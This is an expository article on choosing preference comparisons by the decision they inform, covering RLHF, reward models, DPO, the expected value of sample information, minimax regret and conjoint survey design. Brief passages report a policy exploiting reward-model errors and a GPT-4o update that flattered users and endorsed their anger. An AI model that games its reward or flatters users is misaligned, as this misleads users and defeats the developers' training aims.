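# Designing preference queries around the decisions they inform

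## Preference data and the decisions it serves

Preference data are records of what people chose when asked to compare two or more options. In AI development, the options are usually two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt, and the person choosing is a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Developers train models on these choices to produce more of what people like, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Retailers collect similar data from shoppers, and roboticists collect it from people who watch a simulated car drive in two different ways.

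Each such question is a preference query, or comparison for short. People often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). But an annotator's answer usually costs far more than another machine-written response, so a developer can generate many more pairs than annotators will ever label and has to choose which ones to send them. Han, Goyal and Ma start from this imbalance in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026).

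### From one comparison to a trained policy

A policy is a rule that turns a prompt into a response. The starting policy in RLHF is usually a language model that developers have trained first on a very large body of text and then on examples of good responses.

Liu and colleagues use a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator picked GPT-4's response. The training data includes only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It does not show whether the annotator cared about the correct name or the advice to check, or how strong the preference was.

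To get from bare choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score *r*, its utility, and makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the Ramaphosa response scores one point higher than the Zuma response, the probability that an annotator prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when the gap is three points. Adding ten points to both scores does not change this probability, so comparisons alone cannot show whether two responses are both good or both bad.

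A reward model estimates these scores. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the untrained reward model puts Zuma 0.4 points ahead, it gives the annotator's choice, Ramaphosa, a probability of 40%, for a penalty of 0.91. Once training has put Ramaphosa one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. The same parameters score every other response too, so one answer about South Africa can shift the scores of responses that no annotator has seen.

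*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early large preference dataset, with 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained their annotators closely, but the answers were still noisy. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

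In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only an estimate, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit the errors in it. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but with further optimisation people judged the summaries worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went to summaries that people liked less.

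The usual protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting policy}$$

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each response's starting probability by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Imagine that only the two South Africa responses exist and that the starting policy gives Ramaphosa 40%. With a one-point gap and β = 1, the new policy gives Ramaphosa 64%. With β = 0.5 it gives 83%. How much an error in the estimated reward matters to behaviour therefore depends on β as well as on the error.

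Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the same formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the reward gap between two responses follows from the policy:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)} \right]$$

Here π is the new policy's probability for a response and π₀ is the starting policy's. In the example with β = 1, Ramaphosa moved from 40% to 64% and Zuma from 60% to 36%, and putting those figures into the formula gives the one-point gap. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy directly on the annotators' choices. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Updates are larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. DPO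 is simpler to run, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the same drift penalty.

Preference training sets can combine human judgments with data produced by models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs for DPO. A reward model scored the writing examples, people annotated the instruction-following examples by hand, and the safety examples used refusals generated by the model itself. Because human answers are scarce in such a mixture, it is more important to choose where to use them.

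### What the answers decide

Someone who collects preference data has a pending decision, a choice that will depend on the data. In the pipeline above, the choice is automatic. A training run uses the answers to adjust the policy, and nobody reviews the effect of any single comparison. People also read preference data themselves to decide which behaviour to ask of a model or which model to release.

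In 2025, OpenAI used preference data both to train an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and to decide whether to launch it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the April update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The training run had included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. Before launch, the company also tested the model with a small number of users, whose ratings and side-by-side preferences showed that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' reactions. It began undoing the update within days and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

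More answers of the same kind would probably not have prevented this, because they would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model, which was hardly in doubt. OpenAI says that its user tests lacked the right signals about sycophancy and that it had no specific test for it before deployment. A few answers to a question about sycophancy might have stopped the release.

Decisions about which behaviour to specify involve still more human judgement. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and revises it as it learns about users' preferences. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that OpenAI had instructed to apply the Spec. Staff proposed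 changes to address some of the disagreements, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that rankings of single responses could not show, such as mass manipulation. They also expected public input to change the Spec's highest-level rules less often than its lower-level ones. A comparison is unlikely to affect any decision if it bears only on a rule the company will not change.

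In a training run, a slightly wrong reward usually produces a slightly wrong policy. A release either goes ahead or doesn't, so most errors in the data don't change the decision, but a few reverse it.

### Beliefs, precision and loss

A prior is the probability someone gives a possibility before seeing an answer, and a posterior is the probability they should give it afterwards. Suppose a team must choose between concise and detailed responses as a model's default. It thinks that either 70% of users prefer concise responses or only 30% do, and gives each possibility a prior of 50%. One randomly chosen user picks the concise response. That answer is 70% likely if most users prefer concise responses and 30% likely if most don't, so the posterior that most prefer them is 70%. If the next two users also pick concise, the posterior rises to about 93%. If the second user picks detailed instead,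 it returns to 50%.

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. For the score gap in a Bradley–Terry comparison, each answer contributes *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of choosing the first option. An evenly matched pair contributes 0.25 per answer, and a pair that splits 90 to 10 contributes 0.09. The inverse of the summed contributions approximates the variance of the estimate. A hundred answers on the even pair give a total of 25, a variance of 0.04 and a typical error of 0.2 points. A hundred answers on the 90–10 pair give a typical error of 0.33 points, and it would take about 278 to match the even pair. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, therefore gives the rule to measure where uncertainty is highest.

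People find close pairs harder to judge. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's public survey, scored responses against criteria that participants had written. When two scores were close, people's choices split almost evenly, and larger gaps predicted the preferred response more reliably. Close pairs therefore carry a lot of Fisher information, but the formula for it, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't account for how the estimate will be used.

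Regret is the utility lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, judged by people's true preferences. When someone acts repeatedly while learning, as in the definition in Stanford's *Glossary*, regret is the sum of the losses from every round. Suppose a company is deciding which of two models to release. Model X rates 9 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and model Y rates 5 for accuracy and 8 for warmth. Users put a weight *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on warmth, so the utility of X is 2 + 7*w* and that of Y is 8 − 3*w*. The two are equal at *w* = 0.6, with X better above that and Y better below it. The company does not know *w* and estimates it from comparisons.

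| True weight on accuracy | Estimate | Error | Company releases | Better model | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | X | X | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 | X | Y | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | X | Y | 2.0 |

An error of 0.30 does no harm in the top row, while an error of 0.04 reverses the choice in the middle row. That reversal does little harm because the two models are almost equally good near the tie. An error does serious harm only if it is large and also moves the estimate across 0.6. If the company is confident that *w* lies between 0.7 and 1, no further answer about *w* should change the release, even one that would narrow the estimate considerably. If it thinks *w* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, even a rough answer might prevent a two-point loss.

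In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) simulated a self-driving car whose behaviour depended on a passenger's weights for several features of a drive. They drew 3,000 sets of weights at random. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting drives clustered around a few values because many different weights led to the same driving. Learning the weights more exactly would often have left the car on the same path.

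A decision can also need much less information than the data contain. Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni (2026), in *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization*, study a shop that knows what each product earns but not what customers like, and that can test one selection of products before settling on its final range. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. When the shop observes a single customer, the best rule they find uses only whether the customer bought anything, not which product. That observation cuts the worst-case regret by about 30% with many products at evenly spaced revenues, but there is no reduction with other revenues.

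The same test applies to any proposed preference query, whether the result will be used by a person or in a training run. It asks which further answers could change the decision, given a limited budget. Decision analysts quantify this as the expected value of sample information. If the team choosing between concise and detailed responses had begun 90% sure that concise was more popular, one user who picked the detailed response would lower that to 79%, and a second would lower it to 62%. The team would still choose concise. Only a third in a row would bring it below half, so the answers could change the team's choice only if the budget allowed at least three.

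## How to value a question by the decision it could change

To put a value on a question, decision analysts compare deciding now with deciding after the answer. The question is worth the difference in expected utility between these two plans, before subtracting the cost of asking. The simplest version imagines an answer that reveals the whole truth. Write *U*(*a*, θ) for the utility of action *a* when the truth is θ. The expected value of perfect information is then

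$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth and then picks the best action for it. In the second, they must pick a single action to use whatever the truth is.

Suppose a developer must train a model towards behaviour A or behaviour B. The developer believes that A is better with probability 0.7, and a wrong choice loses 100 units of utility. The expected loss is 30 units for A and 70 for B, so the developer would choose A today. Perfect information would remove the expected loss of 30, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 30 units. No study of A and B can be worth more than that, however large, so the developer can turn down a survey that costs the equivalent of 40 units without looking at its design.

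Real answers are imperfect. If *y* stands for the answer, the expected value of sample information is

$$\text{EVSI} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a E\left[U(a,\theta)\mid y\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

EVSI can't be negative, because the decision-maker is free to ignore the answer, and it can't exceed EVPI.

### One answer about A and B

Suppose the prior probability that A is better is 0.7, and an annotator picks the better behaviour 70% of the time, whether that is A or B. The annotator will say "A" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The probability that A is better and the annotator says "A" is 0.49, so the posterior after this answer is 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. The same steps give the other row.

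| Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability that A is better | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.58 | 0.845 | A | 15.5 |
| "B" | 0.42 | 0.50 | A or B | 50 |

The average loss after hearing the answer is 0.58 × 15.5 + 0.42 × 50 = 30. Deciding now also has an expected loss of 30, so the EVSI is exactly zero.

The answer is still informative. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The developer starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which behaviour is better and ends with 0.78 on average, an information gain of about 0.10 bits. This information doesn't help with the choice, because after "A" the developer does what it would have done anyway, and after "B" the two behaviours are tied, so switching gains nothing. The extra confidence after "A" is no net benefit, since the lost confidence after "B" cancels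 it exactly.

A more accurate annotator changes this.

| Annotator's accuracy | Probability that A is better after "B" | Information gain (bits) | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.88 | 30 |

In this set-up, a single answer has value only if the annotator is more reliable than the developer's existing belief, although two answers from 70%-accurate annotators can have value together. EVSI also depends on the stakes. If a wrong choice lost 1,000 units, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger, but the information gain would stay the same.

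### Why information gain can pick the wrong question

De Lima and Yang give an example in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026). A recruiter could ask a candidate whether they are willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can carry one bit of information, but only the answer about relocation is likely to affect the hiring decision.

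The difference can be harder to spot when both questions are about the same unknown. In the earlier example, a company is choosing between model X, with utility 2 + 7*w*, and model Y, with utility 8 − 3*w*, where *w* is the weight that users put on accuracy rather than warmth. The models tie at *w* = 0.6. If the company thinks *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, the average is 0.4, where Y leads by 6.8 to 4.8, so the company would release Y.

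Suppose the company can ask one question and get an error-free answer. It could ask for a choice between a response rated 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth and one rated 5 and 6. These tie at *w* = 0.4, so the answer splits the range in half and yields a full bit of information. But even if *w* is above 0.4, its average is 0.55, and Y still leads by 6.35 to 5.85. The company releases Y either way, so the EVSI is zero.

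Or it could offer two responses with the same ratings as X and Y, which tie when *w* is 0.6. The chance that *w* is above 0.6 is only one in six, so the answer yields 0.65 bits on average. But if *w* is above 0.6, the company switches to X and gains 0.5 on average, so the EVSI is about 0.083. Learning *w* exactly would be worth no more, because the release depends only on whether *w* is above 0.6.

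Decision value also has a weakness, because somebody has to list the possible decisions first. De Lima and Yang point out that an open-ended interview may have no specified decision to inform, and that an interviewer who learns that a candidate worked at NASA may find a new line of questions worth following. A team that plans to reuse its preference data for choices it can't yet name has a similar reason to care about information gain, though it has much less reason to if it knows what it is deciding.

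### From sampling to eliciting preferences

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in the 1960s. Calculating it is a form of preposterior analysis, so called because the analyst works out the possible posteriors before seeing any data. The unknown is usually a fact about the world, such as how well a drug works, but preference elicitation applies the same calculation to what somebody wants.

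Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one, which is available earlier, raises it more. The best choice depends heavily on how the woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Yet clinicians often applied one utility function to everybody, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35.

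The researchers treated each woman's utilities as random draws from a population and used earlier patients' utilities to form the prior. Their program finds the best strategy under current beliefs, asks the question with the highest EVSI, updates on the answer and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold. Each question is a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Utilities run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so if the woman prefers the certain outcome to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best, her utility for the certain outcome is above 0.6.

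Chajewska and colleagues proved that we need to evaluate only a few of the infinitely many probabilities the lottery could use. As the utility of one outcome rises, the best strategy changes at certain crossing points, where two strategies are equally good. The most valuable question about that outcome always uses one of these points as its probability. In the example of models X and Y, the crossing point is 0.6.

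They used the recorded utilities of 51 women, estimating the prior from four-fifths of the women and testing the method on the rest. The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. Its recommendations fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The worst single loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one, so some women still got poor recommendations despite the low average. The questions were fairly easy, because the probabilities offered were usually far from the point where the woman would be indifferent. However, the answers came from recorded utilities and the program treated them all as correct, whereas a patient answering in person would make mistakes.

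### When one answer is never enough

The program values each question as if it were the last, which is called a myopic approach. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed that this can fail when no single answer could change the decision. Every question then has a myopic value of zero, so the program asks nothing, even if two or three answers together would be very useful.

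Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. The first six are arranged in a circle, and the person loves two neighbouring ones and nearly hates the other four. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the favourite. For each pair, one decision leads to either member with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees the seventh outcome, whose utility is about 0.75. Choosing one of the first six decisions without knowing the favourite pair has an expected utility of only about 0.35, so the seventh decision is best at the start.

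Suppose the person now reveals, without error, that the sixth outcome is a favourite. Two pairs remain possible. Guessing between them gives a utility of 0.95 if the guess is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, since the two pairs share an outcome. The average is 0.725, just below the safe option's 0.75. No single answer about one outcome gives a higher average, so a myopic program recommends the safe option straight away. But three error-free answers are always enough to identify the favourite pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. If each question reduces utility by 0.02, as in Boutilier's experiment, the person would gain 0.20 from the better decision and lose at most 0.06 from the questions.

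Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in steps without seeing the full situation. The hidden state is the person's utility function. At each step the system either asks a question, which has a cost and changes its beliefs, or makes a decision, which ends the process. If *V*(*P*) is the value of holding beliefs *P*, then

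$$V(P) = \max\left\{\max_d EU(d,P),\ \max_q\left[-c_q + \gamma\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,V(P_y)\right]\right\}$$

where *d* is a decision, *c*<sub>q</sub> is the cost of question *q*, *P*<sub>y</sub> is the belief after answer *y*, and γ is a discount for delay. A question now gets credit for the later questions it makes worthwhile. The model also allows for wrong answers, by giving each type of question an error rate.

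Recent work on AI agents uses the same framework. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that can stay silent, ask, assist or act, and that weighs the benefit of a question against the disruption to the user. They propose the POMDP for analysing such agents, without assuming that existing systems solve one.

### Asking about the options worth recommending

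A shopping site may want to show a customer two good laptops and also learn from which one the customer picks. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under broad conditions the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about, so these two aims don't conflict.

Here the value of a recommended set is the expected utility of the item the customer picks from it. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best single recommendation after the customer answers. The proof has two steps for a customer who never makes mistakes.

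First, using a set of options as a question is worth at least as much as using it as a recommendation. After the customer picks a laptop from the set, the site can recommend that laptop, or another one if the choice suggests it would suit the customer better.

Second, any question with two options leads to two possible recommendations, one for each answer. If the site offers both as a set, the customer can choose the better one directly, and so does at least as well as if the site had asked the question and then made a recommendation. Every question therefore has a corresponding recommendation set that is at least as valuable. Together, the two steps mean that the best recommendation set and the best question have the same value, and that the best recommendation set has this value whether the site uses it to recommend or to ask.

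*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with four laptops and two equally likely kinds of customer. Video editors care only about processor speed, and executive travellers care only about battery life.

| Laptop | Battery | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
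| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The two moderate laptops have the highest expected utilities, but recommending them together yields an expected utility of only 0.6. Recommending laptops 1 and 4 yields 1, because each kind of customer finds an ideal machine. Every pair, including this one, is an optimal question with an EVSI of 0.45, because a choice between any two of these laptops shows which kind of customer is choosing. An optimal question can therefore be a poor set to recommend, although the best set to recommend is always an optimal question.

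How well the result holds when customers make mistakes depends on the pattern of those mistakes. If customers pick each wrong option with the same small probability, however bad the option is, the result holds exactly for sets of up to a given size. If mistakes follow the logistic pattern of the Bradley–Terry model, the result holds only approximately. For pairs, the best recommendation set falls short of the best question by at most 0.279/γ, where γ multiplies the utility gap inside the logistic function. Higher values of γ mean fewer mistakes, and the formula in the previous section has γ = 1.

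That guarantee can be meaningless when answers are very noisy and the stakes are small. In another of their examples, a single unknown weight determines the utilities of five options, all between 0 and 1. With γ = 10, the best pair to recommend was also a best question. With γ = 1, the best pair to recommend had an EVSI of 0.005 and the best question had an EVSI of 0.020, while five of the ten possible pairs had an EVSI of zero. Learning the weight perfectly would have been worth only about 0.13, less than the permitted shortfall of 0.279. The best question compared the two options whose utility difference depended most on the weight, which helped distinguish the answers from noise.

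The result also applies only when a single question precedes the decision and both use the same list of options. An annotator usually compares two responses, whereas the developer chooses between whole models or training targets. The developer therefore can't directly infer the best pair of responses to show from the two most promising models to release.

### Deciding without a prior

All of these calculations need a prior, and EVSI can be sensitive to it. If the developer choosing between A and B had started at 0.6 instead of 0.7, one answer from the same annotator would have been worth 10 units instead of zero. Someone who can't defend either number may prefer minimax regret, which needs only a set *W* of possible utility weights. For each option, it finds the largest regret that any weights in *W* could produce. It then chooses the option for which this worst case is smallest:

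$$\min_x\ \max_{w \in W}\left[\max_y U(y,w) - U(x,w)\right]$$

If *w* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, model X's regret is highest at *w* = 0.1, where it is 5, and model Y's is highest at *w* = 0.7, where it is 1. Y is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

A simple rule for choosing the next question, called the current solution strategy, is to have the person compare the recommended option with the rival that would cause the greatest regret. Here that means comparing Y with X, and an error-free answer settles the decision. A more thorough rule is to work out, for every possible question, how much regret could remain after the least helpful answer, and then ask the question that leaves the least. The pair of responses that tied at *w* = 0.4 would fail this test, as it did with EVSI, because the worst-case regret of Y would still be 1 if *w* turned out to be above 0.4. Wang and Boutilier,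 in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several such procedures aimed at reducing minimax regret with as few questions as possible.

Minimax regret doesn't use a prior, which makes it cautious. Suppose *w* is either 0.3, where Y is better by 3 points, or 0.8, where X is better by 2. Minimax regret recommends Y, even if the company has good evidence that *w* is 95% likely to be 0.8, in which case X has the higher expected utility by 1.75 points.

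Caution also requires more questions. Viappiani and Boutilier simulated people looking for student housing among 187 rental listings and choosing from three at a time. The system's recommendations were the best available after about 25 questions, but proving this took about 35. With five listings at a time, these numbers fell to about 10 and 20.

Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. The standard method treats each answer as a fact and rules out any weights that contradict it, so one mistake can permanently exclude the true weights. Viappiani and Boutilier say the method's main limitation is that it cannot handle noisy answers naturally. If the developer choosing between A and B took its 70%-accurate annotator's answer as fact, it would choose wrongly 30% of the time, as often as if it had never asked. Preference data from annotators is very noisy, which favours EVSI even with a rough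 prior. Checking the calculation under several plausible priors shows whether the choice of question depends on the prior.

### Why exact EVSI is expensive

The A-or-B calculation has two actions and two answers. In a realistic problem, the analyst must update the beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question, and search all the actions again after each update. Ten comparisons with two possible answers each can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten comparisons from a list of a hundred.

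A common shortcut is to draw a sample of possible utility functions and average over them. Even then, finding the best single question can be slow. One of Viappiani and Boutilier's datasets, on Boston housing, has 506 items, which make 127,765 pairs. With 1,000 sampled utility functions, scoring every pair as a question takes roughly 130 billion utility evaluations. Their equivalence result lets the analyst score pairs as recommendations instead, which skips the search for a new best item after each answer and cuts the number of evaluations to about 260 million. A greedy method, which picks the best single item and then the best companion for it, needs about 1.5 million.

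For error-free answers, the greedy method guarantees at least 75% of the best pair's value, but that value is the total utility, not the improvement from asking. In the example with five options, the best pair was worth 0.674 without noise, and deciding at once was worth 0.55. Three-quarters of 0.674 is 0.506, so asking nothing would meet the guarantee. In their experiments, Viappiani and Boutilier also used query iteration, which repeats the replacement step from their proof until the set stops changing. It is even faster than the greedy method, but unless it starts from a suitable set, it can settle on a single option, which makes a worthless question.

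Looking several questions ahead takes even more computation. Boutilier did most of this computation in advance by training a function to approximate the value of each question. For a problem with just four outcomes, the main stage of training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, after which choosing a question took a few hundredths of a second. Errors in the approximation sometimes overstated the value of questions, so the system kept asking them after it had enough information to decide.

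Simulation can cause the same error. After the annotator says "B", behaviours A and B are exactly tied, but in a sample of 100 simulated cases one of them will usually come out ahead by chance. If the analyst uses the same sample to choose the action and to score it, the question appears to be worth about 1.7 units on average, although its true value is zero. Scoring the chosen action on a fresh sample removes this bias.

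## Survey designs in market research that target the manager's decision

Market researchers can replace the exact EVSI calculation with a method that takes less computation. They write down the quantities that a manager's decision depends on, then choose the survey questions that estimate those quantities most precisely.

### How conjoint analysis works

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for measuring how much each feature of a product adds to its appeal. The researcher describes a product by its attributes, such as a laptop bag's colour and price, and gives each attribute a few levels, such as $70 and $100 for price. A profile is a combination of levels that describes one hypothetical bag. Respondents rate profiles or choose between them, and the researcher uses their answers to estimate each level's partworth, which is the utility it contributes. In the basic model, a profile's utility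 is the sum of its partworths. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued that people get utility from a product's attributes, not from the product itself.

In early studies, people rated whole profiles. In most studies now, they choose from a small set, which is closer to how they shop, according to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026). Ratings involve simpler mathematics, though, and the main ideas are easier to see by starting with them.

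The design matrix, *X*, records what the survey asks. Each row is a question, and each column corresponds to a quantity to estimate. For a yes-or-no feature, the entry is +1 if the profile has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. The first column is all +1s and corresponds to the average rating. If every bag with a handle also had a logo, and every bag without a handle had none, the handle and logo columns would be identical, and no analysis could separate the two features' effects on ratings. Researchers therefore prefer designs that are balanced (each level appears equally often) and orthogonal (the columns are uncorrelated). Six attributes with five levels each give 15,625 profiles, so a survey can show only a small selection.

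If all ratings are equally noisy, the covariance matrix of the estimated partworths is proportional to (*X*′*X*)⁻¹. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the estimates, and the other entries show which errors tend to move together. Researchers usually reduce this matrix to a single number. With *q* questions and *n* quantities to estimate, the two most common choices are

$$\text{A-error} = \frac{q\,\text{trace}\left[(X'X)^{-1}\right]}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{D-error} = q\,\det\left[(X'X)^{-1}\right]^{1/n}$$

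The trace is the sum of the diagonal, so minimising A-error minimises the average variance. The determinant reflects the volume of the region of plausible partworths given the data, and minimising D-error shrinks that region. A design that gives two uncorrelated partworths variances of 0.1 and 0.4 has the same average variance as one that gives both a variance of 0.25, but its D-error is 20% lower. If a balanced and orthogonal design exists, it is best on both measures, and both errors equal 1.

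Neither measure refers to a decision. Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, note that when the researcher has no prior information, minimising D-error maximises the expected information gain about the partworths. A D-efficient survey can therefore include wasted questions like the one about models X and Y, which yielded a full bit of information but could not change the release.

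### Changing the target

Managers seldom act on a single partworth. A company deciding whether to add a feature compares the feature's value with its price, and a retailer may have to change a store's layout two alterations at a time. Toubia and Hauser put these combinations of partworths into a matrix *M*, with one row for each quantity the manager will act on. In the example of models X and Y, X rates 4 points higher for accuracy and 6 points lower for warmth, so *M* would have the single row (4, −6).

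If the partworth estimates have a covariance matrix proportional to (*X*′*X*)⁻¹, the estimates of the manager's quantities have one proportional to *M*(*X*′*X*)⁻¹*M*′. A second matrix, *W*, has a weight for each quantity on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new criterion is the weighted average variance:

$$M_1\text{-error} = \frac{q\,\text{trace}\left[W M (X'X)^{-1} M'\right]}{\text{trace}(W)}$$

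Toubia and Hauser call this criterion the M<sub>A</sub>-error when the weights are equal. If *M* lists the partworths one by one, the M<sub>A</sub>-error reduces to the ordinary A-error. A later section covers a similar criterion that researchers have since derived for training language models.

Their main example is a manufacturer considering five features for an electronic device. Each feature costs $16.50 to provide, and the prices in the survey span $50. The manufacturer will add a feature if customers value it more than a $16.50 price cut. Write *u*<sub>j</sub> for the partworth of feature *j* and *u*<sub>p</sub> for the partworth of a $50 price cut. Since $16.50 is 33% of $50, the manufacturer should add the feature if

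$$m_j = u_j - 0.33\,u_p > 0$$

Toubia and Hauser start from a balanced and orthogonal survey with 12 questions. If the variance of a single rating is 1, every partworth estimate has a variance of 1/12, or 0.0833. Each *m*<sub>j</sub> also contains a share of the error in the price estimate, so its variance is 0.0833 × (1 + 0.33²) = 0.0924, and the M<sub>A</sub>-error is 1.1089. The five estimates are correlated because they share a price estimate, so if the survey understates how much customers care about price, all five features look better than they are.

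The original survey shows only the highest and lowest prices. In the redesigned survey, each profile has between one and four features, and the price rises by $16.50 with each extra feature, give or take about 50 cents. Two profiles that differ by one feature therefore differ in price by roughly what the feature costs, so their ratings bear directly on whether the feature is worth adding. The redesign reduces the variance of each *m*<sub>j</sub> to 0.0833, removes the correlations and lowers the M<sub>A</sub>-error by 9.8%, to 1.00. It goes against the usual advice to set prices at their extremes, which gives the most precise estimate of the price partworth.

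In exchange, the redesign is less flexible. Price hardly varies independently of the number of features, so the survey provides almost no information about price on its own. Toubia and Hauser mention that the variance of the price partworth increases, and their matrices imply a 10,000-fold increase. If a feature turned out to cost $17 instead of $16.50, the variance of the estimate that matters would be 0.167 under the redesign and 0.093 under the original design. At $20, it would be about 4.2, compared with 0.097. A company that isn't sure of its costs would do better with the original survey.

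The criterion also doesn't fully measure decision value, because it counts squared errors in each *m*<sub>j</sub> whether or not they could change the sign of *m*<sub>j</sub>. Suppose a pilot study has already shown that customers value one feature at about $60 and another at about $17. More precision on the first feature can't change the decision, but with equal weights it counts as much toward the M<sub>A</sub>-error as more precision on the second. The manager can partly correct for this by giving the first feature a low weight in *W*.

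Making the manager's estimates uncorrelated and equally precise is not enough either. Toubia and Hauser's *Technical Appendices to "On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs"* constructs a design with both properties whose M<sub>A</sub>-error is 1.36, while an ordinary orthogonal design for the same decision has an error of 1.02.

### Searching for a design, and what it gains

Most decisions don't lead to a neat redesign like this one, so researchers search for a good design by computer. Toubia and Hauser use an exchange algorithm, the modified Fedorov algorithm. It starts with any complete design, tries replacing the first question with every possible question not already in the design, and makes the swap that lowers the error most. It then does the same for each remaining question, and repeats the whole process until no swap lowers the error. The same program can minimise the A-, D-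 or M-error, since only the error calculation changes.

The algorithm can stop at a design that no single swap improves, even when a very different design would be better. Checking every design is infeasible. Liu and Tang (2015), in *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs*, count about 7 × 10³⁴ possible surveys with just eight questions, each offering three products described by four three-level attributes. Researchers usually run the search from many starting points, between 100 and 1,000 in the studies Liu and Tang review, and keep the best result.

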